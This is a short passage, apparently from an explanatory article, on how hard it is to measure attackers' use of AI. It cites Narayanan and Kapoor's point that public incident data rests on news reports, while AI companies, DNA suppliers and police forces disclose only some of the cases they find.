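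Failed attempts should be more common than successful ones, so they could reveal a change sooner. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers know very little about how attackers use AI, partly because the main public database of incidents relies on news reports. The best evidence of an increase would be in the records of AI companies, DNA suppliers and police forces, which publish only some of the cases they find.
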